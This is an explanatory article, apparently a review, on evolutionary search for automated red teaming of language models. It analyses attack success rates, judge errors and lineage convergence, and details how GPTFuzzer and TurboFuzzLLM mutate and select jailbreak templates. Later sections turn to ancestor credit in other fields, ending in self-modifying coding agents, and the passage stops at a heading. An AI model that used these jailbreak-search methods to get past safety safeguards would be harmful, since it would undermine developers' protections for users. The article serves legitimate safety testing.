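# Evolutionary Search with Inherited Credit for Automated Red Teaming of AI Models

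## How evolutionary search is used to find model failures

Red teaming an AI model means deliberately searching for inputs that make it behave badly, so that its developers can fix the failures. People first did this by hand. Automated red teaming uses software instead, and one method is evolutionary search, in which a program varies a set of prompts, scores each one by how badly the model fails, keeps those that cause the worst failures and varies them again. The program only needs to send the model text and read the replies, without access to the model's internals. The best-known weakness of evolutionary search is that it tends to find the same failure repeatedly, and much of the research on it concerns how to assign credit to prompts and keep them varied.

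### The target, the judge and the attack success rate

The model under test is the target. A judge reads the target's response and decides whether it counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, a specialised classifier or a general chat model with grading instructions. Evolutionary searches usually use a numeric score from the judge, often between 0 and 1, as the prompt's fitness, the quantity they try to raise.

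Most studies report an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that this is usually the share of goals, such as test questions, on which an attack succeeded, rather than the share of attacks that worked, and that studies allow different numbers of tries per goal. If a prompt makes the target fail with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a prompt that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. One published comparison used 392 sampled responses per question for its own method and one for the rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues also put unmodified questions to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, 50 times each at a setting that makes its output very random. The judge recorded at least one failure on 83% of the questions.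 The best of 17 purpose-built attack methods in an earlier study reached 88%, with a slightly different judge.

A judge can miss real failures and flag harmless responses, and these mistakes need not cancel out. Let α be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The expected attack success rate is then TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Suppose two targets both fail half the time. If the judge catches 90% of the first target's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless responses, the reported rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second target's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, the reported rate is 46%. The second target looks safer, even though both fail equally often and the judge is right 80% of the time on each.

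Automated judges make enough errors to affect an evolutionary search. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared them with human votes on 596 responses. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the failures that people saw, while a specialised classifier caught 97% but flagged too many harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, found judges on average only slightly better than chance. Its sample was hard because it included only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and judges may do much better on ordinary output. But an evolutionary search produces a similar sample, since it keeps whatever scores high, including false alarms. In the optimised attacks that the study followed, human ratings of harm stayed roughly level throughout the optimisation.

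### What hand-written tests and repeated sampling miss

Hand-written tests miss failures that their writers don't think of or can't afford to test for. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for that one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses Tay as an example of an oversight that manual testing leaves. Experts can probe more deeply than a fixed list of questions, but their work is expensive, hard to reproduce and hard to repeat for every new model version and category of threat, according to *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025).

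Perez and colleagues had a language model write the test questions. They sampled half a million questions from this attacker model and put them to a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, which gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%). Each question was sampled independently, so one that nearly worked had no influence on the next, and the attacker model's biases determined how often each topic came up. When the researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with offensive replies as the reward, the failure rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word.

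Later attackers also lose variety as they become more successful. A reward for success alone doesn't encourage variety, because an attacker can score as well by repeating its best prompt, and *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes attackers that do almost exactly this. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss in three training runs. The attacker ended with about 62% of its initial variety, while its success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The experiment used small open models and 26 test behaviours, and variety rose at first in two of the runs, so the overall decline is more reliable than the exact figure. Bonuses for novelty help only partly. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that attackers with such bonuses often still settled on a few easy kinds of failure.

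OpenAI encountered this problem at a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that an attacker trained against a single defending model often narrowed to one class of attack, so they trained it against many defenders at once. They also found that, with the same number of queries to the target, an attacker that revised its attempts based on earlier responses succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, which is a reason to search iteratively.

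### The loop, step by step

Evolutionary search repeatedly revises prompts and doesn't train an attacker or any other model. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) describes a simple version of the loop. Its target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the attack results are dated, but later systems follow much the same sequence of steps.

1. The program starts from a population of seed prompts. ToxSearch drew 100 at random from a pool of 2,481 questions in public datasets.
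2. It selects parents, the candidates that it will vary. ToxSearch normally takes one high scorer and one lower scorer. If several generations pass without a new best score it adds a second lower scorer, and if the average score is falling it adds a second high scorer.
3. A language model rewrites one parent (mutation) or merges two (crossover) to make new prompts, the children.
4. The program sends each child to the target and collects the response.
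5. The judge scores the response. In ToxSearch this was Google's Perspective API, a moderation tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1.
6. The program decides which candidates survive. ToxSearch removes those that score no more than 3% of the best score so far, and classes as high scorers those that reach at least 70% of it. Then the loop goes back to parent selection, for 50 generations in all.

Most child prompts are no better than their parents. Shelar and Desell used twelve ways of varying a prompt, and under every one of them the average child scored lower than its parents. With some, more than half of the output was unusable, in part because the model writing the variants refused. The search advances through selection, which keeps the rare better child and uses it to produce new prompts. The results are therefore sensitive to how the search decides which prompts survive. An early version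 of ToxSearch, which held the population at a fixed size, quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic responses, so the researchers let the population grow.

Candidates can also be plans for whole conversations, as in *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a system from the company Reinforce Labs. The model that edits a plan can first read the transcript of the conversation in which the plan failed.

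### How one lineage takes over

Suppose a search starts with five seeds, A to E. In each generation, the two highest-scoring candidates have two children each, and the best five of the nine candidates survive. Candidates are named by descent, so A1 and A2 are children of A, and A11 is a child of A1. The numbers are invented.

| Generation | The five candidates and their scores | Descended from A (A included) |
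|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.30, B 0.28, C 0.20, D 0.15, E 0.10 | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | A1 0.45, A2 0.35, A 0.30, B 0.28, B1 0.25 | 3 of 5 |
| 3 | A11 0.60, A12 0.50, A1 0.45, A21 0.40, A22 0.38 | 5 of 5 |

By generation 3 the whole population descends from A. C, D and E dropped out after one round without having a child. A chain in which each candidate is a variation of the one before, such as A, A1, A11, is called a lineage, and A together with all its descendants is a clade. This population shows premature convergence, which means it consists of near-copies of one good solution before the search has found any others. A chart of the average score would not reveal the problem, because the average more than doubles, from 0.21 to 0.47.

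Suppose D was two edits away from a different and more serious failure. Its child D1 would have scored 0.12, and D1's child D11 would have scored 0.90. The search never reached D11 because D's score was too low for it to be selected as a parent.

Inherited credit is reward that a candidate, or the edit that made it, receives because the candidate's descendants did well. A simple version rates each candidate by the average score of its clade, which is the candidate and all its descendants, including discarded ones. After generation 3, A would have a rating of 0.43 instead of its own 0.30. B, whose second child scored 0.22 and did not survive, would have 0.25 instead of 0.28. Inherited credit would therefore push the search further towards A. But if D had been allowed a child and a grandchild, its rating would have been 0.39, close to A's and far above its own 0.15. Inherited credit can make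 up for an ancestor's low initial score, but only after the search has used queries to test the descendants.

### Deceptive, flat and noisy landscapes

Researchers often picture a search problem as a landscape in which each candidate is a place, candidates one edit apart are neighbours, and fitness is height. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (Verel, 2007) describes the usual image of a population that walks uphill and can get stuck on a minor peak.

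A landscape is deceptive when following higher fitness leads away from the best solutions. The route from D was deceptive because the first step towards 0.90 lowered the score from 0.15 to 0.12. A judge that gives partial credit could create the same problem. For example, it may score a long, harmless response about a forbidden topic above a flat refusal. The search would then keep refining prompts that produce such responses, when it would have to pass through lower-scoring variants that the target refuses to reach the prompts that cause a real failure.

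On a flat landscape, neighbouring candidates all have the same score, so the scores cannot guide the search. *The Road to VEGAS* (2012) defines a plateau as a connected set of solutions with equal fitness, and a portal as a member of that set with at least one better neighbour. Until the search finds a portal by chance, it can only wander among equally fit solutions. Red teaming easily produces plateaus. If the judge returns only pass or fail and the target refuses nearly everything, almost every candidate scores zero. Qiao and colleagues therefore record the most severe response at any point in a conversation alongside the success rate, so that a plan that drew partial compliance before a refusal outranks one that the target refused throughout. Plateaus can also form at the top of the scale. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues note in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) that a judge's scores cannot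 distinguish between prompts that have reached the maximum, so they had their judge compare pairs of responses instead.

A landscape is noisy when the same prompt scores differently on repetition. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so noise is normal in red teaming, but Shelar and Desell's ToxSearch scored each prompt only once. If twenty equally good prompts each succeed one time in ten and the program tries each of them once, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and selection will then favour prompts that succeeded by luck. Repeated trials reduce the problem but use more of the query budget, and EvoFlint runs three per plan.

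### What a search can be asked for

Premature convergence does little harm when the goal is to find one failure, as long as the leading lineage reaches one. A single confirmed example proves that the target can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from most of their criticism because it is not presented as a measurement.

Developers need to find many different failures to repair a model, which is harder than finding one. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that a narrow set of attacks is of limited use for diagnosing a model or training it to resist. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, observe that most evolutionary work on prompts optimises a single objective and returns one result or a small set. Even a search designed for variety may not produce it. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red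 Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared five set-ups, four of which grouped similar prompts together. In all five, the highest-scoring prompts grew more alike as the search went on. In one of the four, 34 of the 70 top-scoring prompts that belonged to no group traced back to a single seed.

A developer about to release a model may also want evidence that few failures remain. Perez and colleagues reasoned that when no test produces a failure, this is evidence of low risk on the kind of inputs tested, but they warned against treating their method as exhaustive. EvoFlint's results show how hard it is to interpret a search that finds no failures. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, EvoFlint succeeded on none of the chemical and biological test questions but on 91% of those about cybercrime. The lack of successes on chemical and biological questions probably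 reflects strong safeguards, but the search used five generations, one judge and a limited budget, and Qiao and colleagues leave open whether more generations or different seeds would change the result. Wallace and colleagues similarly caution that although GPT-Red beat human testers on a set of existing scenarios, people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that it did not cover.

Four changes to the loop recur in work on these aims. Ancestor credit bases the choice of parent or edit on both a candidate's own score and how well its descendants did. Novelty search replaces the judge's score with a measure of how different a candidate is from earlier ones. MAP-Elites changes which candidates survive. It sorts them into the cells of a grid by features such as risk category, and each competes only with the current best in its cell. Fitness sharing divides the judge's score by a measure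 of how many similar candidates there are, so the tenth near-copy of a good prompt is worth less than the first.

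## GPTFuzzer: credit passed back up a family tree of prompts

GPTFuzzer is an early red-teaming system with inherited credit. It stores its prompts as a family tree, and when a new prompt makes the target fail, every ancestor of that prompt receives the same reward. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested it in *GPTFUZZER* against chat models of that year, mainly Llama-2-7B-Chat, so its success rates are weak evidence about current models. Their comparison of ways to choose a parent prompt is still relevant to whether ancestor credit helps.

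### From software fuzzing to prompt templates

Fuzzing, which dates from 1990, is a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Yu and colleagues modelled GPTFuzzer on AFL, a fuzzer that keeps a pool of useful inputs called seeds. AFL picks a seed, alters it and runs the program on the result. If the new input makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached, AFL adds it to the pool.

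GPTFuzzer uses templates, which are reusable pieces of text with a gap for a test question. It starts with 77 human-written templates shared online. In each round, it picks a template, has ChatGPT rewrite it or merge it with another, fills in the questions and sends the results to the target. The judge is a small classifier that Yu and colleagues trained on responses they had labelled by hand. It matched their labels on 96% of the responses they held back for checking. GPTFuzzer adds a new template to the pool if it works on at least one question and discards it otherwise.

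AFL keeps inputs that reach new code. A language model has no comparable signal, so GPTFuzzer keeps any template that works, including a near-copy of one it already has. Only the choice of which template to alter next can push the search towards variety.

The tree also has a precedent in fuzzing. In *Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021) noticed that most fuzzers rated each input separately. As long as one part of a program kept yielding new code, the fuzzer prioritized inputs that reached it and neglected the rest. Zhao and colleagues linked each input to the one it came from. A small change to an input usually changes the program's route through its code only slightly, so a branch of the family tree roughly matches a region of the program, and the fuzzer can compare whole branches. On one set of test programs, their fuzzer found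 87 vulnerabilities, while four other fuzzers found between 73 and 83.

### The selection score

GPTFuzzer chooses templates with a formula called the upper confidence bound, or UCB:

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, N is the total number of rounds, n is the number of times the program has selected this template, and c is a constant that weights the second term. The first term favours templates that have done well. The second is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the program selects the template more often.

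Suppose c is 0.5 and the search has run for 100 rounds. One template has an average reward of 0.40 after 30 selections, and another has 0.25 after 4. Their scores are 0.67 and 0.93, so the program picks the second. If the second template's average stays at 0.25, its score falls to 0.65 after ten more selections, and the first template is ahead.

A template's reward comes from its children. PandaGuard is a software library that includes a version of GPTFuzzer. Its *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gptfuzzer_attack.fuzzer.selection* shows that, under UCB, the program adds a new template's success rate to its parent's record, never to the new template's own record. Even plain UCB therefore uses inherited credit, but only across one generation.

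Yu and colleagues warn that UCB may keep returning to a template that succeeded early, and so to a single lineage. The formula also favors large families because a new template has n = 0 and thus the largest possible bonus, so the program tries it almost at once. A seed with no working children gets this bonus only for itself, while a family gets it again for each working template it adds.

### Walking down the tree and passing credit back

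Yu and colleagues designed a selection rule called MCTS-Explore to counter this crowding. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a general method for choosing which branch of a tree to examine next. Each round has six steps.

1. The program starts at an artificial root, whose children are the 77 seeds.
2. It moves to the child with the highest score. N now stands for the number of visits to the parent and n for the number of visits to the child, so a template competes only with its siblings.
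3. After each move it stops with probability p. Otherwise it moves down again, until it reaches a template without children.
4. It alters the template at which it stopped and tests the result, the mutant.
5. If the mutant works on at least one question, the program takes its success rate and subtracts α times the length of the path. If the result is below β, it uses β instead. A mutant that fails on every question earns 0.
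6. The program adds this reward to the record of every template on the path and counts one more visit for each.

GPTFuzzer uses early stopping because ordinary Monte Carlo tree search selects only templates without children, so even a good template would drop out of selection once it had one surviving child. Zhao and colleagues had addressed the same problem by giving each parent an extra leaf that stood for the parent itself, so that it could compete with its children on score. GPTFuzzer instead stops at a parent at random, with probability p. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives p = 0.1 for a revised version of the system, which means that one in ten visits to a parent ends there.

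The same version sets α to 0.1 and β to 0.2. Suppose the program walks from the root to a seed S, then to its child S1 and its grandchild S11, and stops. It alters S11, and the mutant works on 70 of 100 questions. The path has four nodes, counting the root, so the reward is 0.70 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.30. The update then looks like this, with invented starting values:

| Template | Visits before | Average before | Reward added | Average after |
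|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 9 | 0.20 | 0.30 | (9 × 0.20 + 0.30) / 10 = 0.21 |
| S1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | (4 × 0.20 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.22 |
| S11 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 | (1 × 0.00 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.15 |

Every ancestor on the path receives the same 0.30, whether it is the mutant's parent or its great-grandparent. The averages move by different amounts only because the older templates have longer records. The rule doesn't account for which edit made the difference, so if the decisive change first appeared in S1, S still gets full credit for it. When the program merges two templates, the ancestors of the second get nothing unless they are also on the path.

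The length penalty lowers the reward for every ancestor on a path equally, by an amount that grows with the path's length. This makes deep families less attractive than shallow ones. Some other systems instead use credit that decays with distance, so distant ancestors receive less than near ones.

Because of the floor β, a mutant on a path of four nodes gets a reward of 0.20 whether it works on 1% or 60% of the questions. On a path of eight nodes, even a perfect mutant gets only 0.20. The best templates against Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on about 60% of the questions, so with these settings a mutant on any path of four or more nodes got either about 0.20 or nothing. PandaGuard's code instead multiplies the reward by a factor that falls by 0.1 with each level of depth, down to a minimum of β. If the factor is 0.8, mutants with success rates of 1% and 60% get 0.008 and 0.48. Anyone who repeats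 these experiments would need to know which formula they are using.

### The comparison on Llama 2

Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on Llama-2-7B-Chat with four ways of choosing the next template: random selection, round-robin (which takes the templates in turn), UCB and MCTS-Explore. The first two ignore past results. Each run had 50,000 queries, enough to test 500 new templates on 100 questions. In 2024 they repeated the experiment with plain Monte Carlo tree search as a fifth method, and reported averages over five runs. The 2024 questions were harder, since none of the 77 seeds had worked on any of them.

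| Selection method | Best template, 2023 | Best five, 2023 | Best template, 2024 | Best five, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37% | 55% | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Round-robin | 29% | 59% | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Plain Monte Carlo tree search | not tested | not tested | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% | 57.8% | 85.0% |

The "best template" columns give the share of questions on which the most successful template worked. The "best five" columns, usually called top-5 success, give the share on which at least one of the five most successful templates worked.

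Most of the gain over random selection comes from using past results at all. In 2023, UCB beat random selection by 18 points with the best template and by 26 with the best five. MCTS-Explore added another 5 and 6 points, respectively.

Yu and colleagues also drew the family tree that each method produced. Random selection and round-robin spread their attempts fairly evenly over the seeds. UCB's tree grew mostly in a few lineages, and plain tree search showed the same pattern in 2024. MCTS-Explore tried more of the seeds than UCB did and then concentrated on the branches that were working. The drawings come without a count of surviving lineages or a measure of how similar the templates were. Broad trees don't guarantee good results, since the two methods with the most even trees had the lowest success rates.

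### Starting from templates that had never worked

The 77 seeds had failed on 46 of the 100 questions in the 2023 set. Yu and colleagues gave GPTFuzzer up to 500 queries for each of these 46 questions and stopped at the first success. It solved 43 of them when it started with all the seeds. They then kept only the 47 seeds that had failed on all 100 questions against Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPTFuzzer solved 21 of the 46 questions with these seeds, but it needed about twice as many queries on average (359, against 178 with all the seeds). It solved all 46 with only the five best seeds, in about 22 queries each.

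A template can therefore score zero and still be close to one that works. Yu and colleagues suggest that the failed templates contained usable techniques but were too weak on their own, or that developers had trained the model against those exact texts. Either way, a search would lose useful ancestors if it dropped candidates because of their own low scores. The five-seed example in the previous section dropped D for this reason.

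Inherited credit can't explain the result, however. When the program attacks a single question, it stops at the first mutant that succeeds and discards those that fail, so no mutant ever becomes a parent. The 21 solutions must therefore all have been direct children of the original seeds. Every reward is zero until the last query, so the exploration bonus alone decides the order and the seeds take turns. GPTFuzzer would not have found the route from D through D1 to D11 if D1 had failed on every question, because it keeps failed templates only when they are seeds.

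The judge's mistakes also matter more here than in the other experiments, because one false alarm is enough to count a question as solved. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless responses used to check it. Its error rate on Llama's refusals must have been much lower, or hardly any question would have remained unsolved after 500 queries. But even one false alarm per thousand responses would make about 18 of the 46 questions (39%) look solved.

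Runs on all 100 questions at once give better evidence about low-scoring ancestors, because successful mutants become parents in those runs. Starting from the 47 failed seeds, the best template worked on 53% of the questions and the best five on 93%, compared with 60% and 87% from all the seeds. In the 2024 experiment, every seed began with a score of zero on every question, and the best descendants still reached 58%. So templates that never worked can have successful descendants. But neither experiment compared ancestor credit with another rule on the failed seeds alone, so the seeds' permanent place in the pool and the exploration bonus may have been enough to find those descendants.

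### Whether the credit rule explains the gain

MCTS-Explore differs from UCB in several ways. It credits the whole path instead of only the parent, compares templates with their siblings instead of the entire pool, sometimes stops early, and penalises long paths. The 5-point and 6-point gains reported in 2023 could come from any of these differences, and they were reported without a measure of spread.

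The repeated runs from 2024 help in judging whether MCTS-Explore's lead over UCB was due to chance. MCTS-Explore's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points for the best template and 3.6 for the best five, and its leads over UCB were 4.0 and 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues give no spread for UCB. If its runs varied as much, the first lead is about twice its standard error and the second about one and a half times. A small real advantage is therefore plausible for the best template but uncertain for the best five.

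Plain tree search is the more informative comparison because it passes credit to every ancestor but has neither early stopping nor the penalty. It did 3 to 4 points worse than UCB, so crediting all ancestors was not enough to beat crediting only the parent. The two additions produced the 7 to 8 point improvement from plain tree search to MCTS-Explore. These results don't show that ancestor credit is useless, because plain tree search is also handicapped by never returning to a template that has children. A fair test would keep early stopping and the penalty and change only which templates receive the reward.

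The size of the credit seems to matter little. Yu and colleagues found fairly stable results when they varied α between 0.1 and 0.5. At an α of 0.5, their published formula subtracts at least 1.0 from every reward, since even the shortest path has two nodes. Every successful mutant then earns the minimum reward, whether it worked on one question or all of them. If the runs followed that formula, the search did about as well when the credit reflected only whether a template's descendants had succeeded at all.

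None of these figures counts distinct failures. The best-five score reflects variety slightly better than the best-template score, which measures only one template, because five near-copies would add little to one another. In the 2024 averages, UCB's other four templates worked on about 60% of the questions its best one missed. The equivalent figure for MCTS-Explore was about 64%, so if its broader tree produced more varied attacks, the effect on this measure was small. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the generated templates often share expressions or structures with the human-written ones, and that finding new patterns of attack remains difficult.

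Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TurboFuzzLLM*, ran into this limit when they used GPTFuzzer at Amazon Web Services. The templates it found often worked on the same questions and left the harder ones unsolved. Their system removes a question once any template has worked on it, so later templates get no credit for succeeding on it again. It also replaces the tree search with a flat record that credits only the template just altered, and learns which kinds of edit work well on the descendants of each seed.

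Their tests on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used 200 questions and 4,000 queries. The full system succeeded on 98% of the questions and found 38 working templates. When Goel and colleagues replaced the flat record with the tree search, the success rate fell to 72% and the number of working templates to 14. The difference almost disappeared when the program chose its edits at random. The flat record then reached 75% with 22 templates, and the tree search 76% with 20. With only one result for each set-up, it is hard to tell whether the tree search works badly with learned edits or had an unlucky run. The two methods also differ in how they use the record to choose a template, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the credit rule.

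Abandoning failing templates early had a much larger effect than the choice between tree and flat record. The system drops a template after it has failed on a tenth of the questions in a row, and without this rule success fell from 98% to 31%. The original GPTFuzzer has no such rule. It reached 28% with 4,000 queries. Each template used close to 200 of them, which left room for fewer than 30 new templates, too few to grow much of a family tree. With 20,000 queries it reached 69%.

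Later work still uses tree search to choose what to alter next. *AgentVigil* (2025) applies it to attacks on AI agents through text the agents read while working, and combines it with strong starting templates and a scoring method that adapts during the search. Its high success rates were measured with all three together.

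## Ancestor credit outside red teaming: operator rewards, archives and coding agents

GPTFuzzer gives every ancestor on a path the same reward, but its tests don't show whether that helps. Researchers have also used inherited credit in numerical optimisation, robotics and the development of coding agents. The rules for assigning it differ in what receives the credit (a type of edit, a parent or a whole clade) and in whether a candidate earns it by scoring well or by adding something new to an archive.

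### Crediting the edits behind a success

Most evolutionary programs have several search operators, which are ways of changing a candidate, such as rephrasing a prompt or merging two prompts. A program can learn during the search which operators to use more often. But if it rewards operators only for immediate results, an operator that made a useful first step gets no credit for a success that comes two edits later.

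Historical credit passes part of the reward back to earlier operators. Whitacre (2007), in *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms*, describes the usual rule. Each candidate carries a record of the operators that produced it and its ancestors. When a new candidate scores above the population's median, the program hands out a reward of 1, and an operator used L steps earlier receives

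credit = γ^L × reward

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a program rephrases a prompt, merges the result with another prompt and then shortens it. If the shortened version succeeds, shortening gets a credit of 1, merging gets 0.5 and rephrasing gets 0.25.

Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2006), in *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested a version of this idea, which they trace to a 1991 handbook by Davis. Their program chose among ten operators on ten numerical test problems. It halved the credit at each step back and stopped after six steps, when less than 2% remained. Programs with historical credit did clearly better than programs that credited only the latest operator.

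But the comparison overstates the gain. Half of the programs with direct credit could not adapt, because they rewarded only statistical outliers and their measurements were always 0 or 1. Judging by the published effect sizes, historical credit's advantage was about a third as large among the programs that could adapt. The decay also had little effect in preliminary tests, although Whitacre and colleagues had expected it to matter. Crediting only the parent that the child most resembled helped more.

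Ancestors can also get credit for a success they did little to bring about. Suppose A has one child, B, and B has one child, C, which then has many successful descendants. A and B would share the credit for whatever made C special. Whitacre calls this genetic hitchhiking and removes the credit of any candidate whose link to the current population runs through a single child. GPTFuzzer does not correct for this.

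Whitacre also measured how well a candidate's own score predicts its influence, defined as the largest number of its descendants alive at one time. In a population of 50, even candidates in the top fifth by score had a median influence of only about 5. The rare candidates with very large influence nearly all had top scores on a simple problem with one peak, but some had low scores on a deceptive problem. This supports looking beyond a candidate's own score, but a search can't simply favour low scorers, because most of them had almost no influence.

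### Crediting parents whose children enter the archive

Some evolutionary searches keep an archive of candidates that differ in chosen features, such as where a robot ends up after a movement. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, proposed giving each candidate a curiosity score and selecting parents from the archive so that higher-scoring candidates are more likely to be chosen. The score starts at 0, rises by 1 each time one of the candidate's children enters the archive, and falls by 0.5 each time a child doesn't.

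If the archive is a grid, a child enters when its cell is empty or when it outscores the candidate already there. A parent therefore gains nothing from children that repeat an earlier success. If a share p of its children enter, its score changes by p − 0.5 × (1 − p) per child on average, which is positive only when p is above one third. When a parent is near unexplored cells, its score rises and it has more children until those cells are full, and then its score falls. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), an overview of the field, describes the score as a model of the probability that a candidate's offspring will enter the archive. Only the immediate parent receives credit.

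Cully and Demiris compared ways of choosing parents on three simulated robot tasks. Curiosity had at most a small advantage over random selection from the archive when an arm with eight joints learned to reach every point around it. Its advantage was larger on the other two tasks, in which a six-legged robot learned to walk in every direction or to walk straight ahead with many different gaits. On the gait task, random selection took 20,000 rounds to reach a level of total quality that curiosity reached in 11,000 to 13,500, depending on the type of archive.

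A conventional evolutionary search, which selected parents by fitness, found the fastest gait on that task but had the worst coverage of gaits. Its poor coverage was not due to fitness selection alone, because it also took parents from a small current population, while the curiosity search used the whole archive. On the arm task, selecting by fitness from a whole grid archive worked about as well as selecting by curiosity. Selecting by curiosity did poorly there when parents came from a population of 200 instead of an archive of about 6,000. Cully and Demiris suspect that the parents with the highest scores had already dropped out of the population.

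### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its clade

A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. Some agents can edit their own software. Each edit produces a new agent, which developers test on programming tasks. The new agent may then edit itself, so the agents form a family tree. Two earlier systems, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine, select which agent to modify mainly by its own test score. SICA selects the best agent so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects at random, with odds that depend on an agent's score and number of children.

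Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. An edit might make an agent better at improving its own code without immediately helping it solve more test tasks. They call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch. Their system, released in 2025, takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade and from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement.

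#### The definition and the estimate

Clade metaproductivity, or CMP, measures an agent's promise by the best agent that its clade will eventually contain. If the search can identify its best agent, the definition is

CMP(T, a) = E[max U(a′), over all a′ in C(T_B, a)]

T is the current family tree and T_B is the tree when the budget runs out. C(T_B, a) is the clade of agent a in that final tree, and U is the share of tasks an agent solves. E is the average over all the ways the search might continue. Wang and colleagues prove that a program with exact CMP values could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters and that every edit uses the same amount of the budget. In practice the program has to estimate CMP, so the proof doesn't guarantee good choices.

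The estimate pools the test results of the whole clade:

estimated CMP = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

The estimate averages past results, although the quantity being estimated is defined by the best future descendant. The program reduces this difference by testing promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

The program chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)), where S and F are the clade's passes and failures, and it modifies the agent with the highest draw. A Beta distribution covers the values between 0 and 1 and narrows as results accumulate, so an agent whose clade has few results sometimes gets a high draw and is chosen. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It rises from 1 at the start to 2 at the halfway point, which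 makes the choices less random.

The program also decides at each step whether to create an agent or test an existing one. It creates one when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. It chooses which agent to test based on each agent's own record. It tests the agent on one task at a time, so a weak agent doesn't use up a full set of tests.

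#### A weaker parent with a stronger clade

Suppose agents P and Q have each had 20 tests, and each has two children with 20 tests. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Own passes | Children's passes | Clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 20 and 5 of 20 | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Q | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 and 13 of 20 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

A program that selects agents by their own scores would modify P. With τ = 1, the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws from Beta(25, 37) for P and Beta(34, 28) for Q, and Q's draw is higher about 95% of the time. With the same results halfway through the budget, it would be higher 99% of the time. The children are candidates too, and Q's better child, with a pass rate of 65%, would often get a higher draw than Q. Clade credit makes the program more likely to start another branch from Q but doesn't guarantee it.

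#### How well the estimate predicts later agents

Wang and colleagues compared each agent's estimate with the best score among its descendants. To avoid using the answer in the prediction, they left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant. For the two rival systems, the prediction was the agent's own score. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear prediction, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

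| System | SWE-bench subset, weighted | SWE-bench subset, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more tests. Clade results predicted best in every column, but on the SWE-bench subset the unweighted lead over SICA was small. Each system's figures also come from the tree it grew, so differences between the trees may explain part of the gap. The advantage also depends on having descendants to test, because the clade estimate for an agent with no children is just that agent's own score.

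#### What the better estimate achieved

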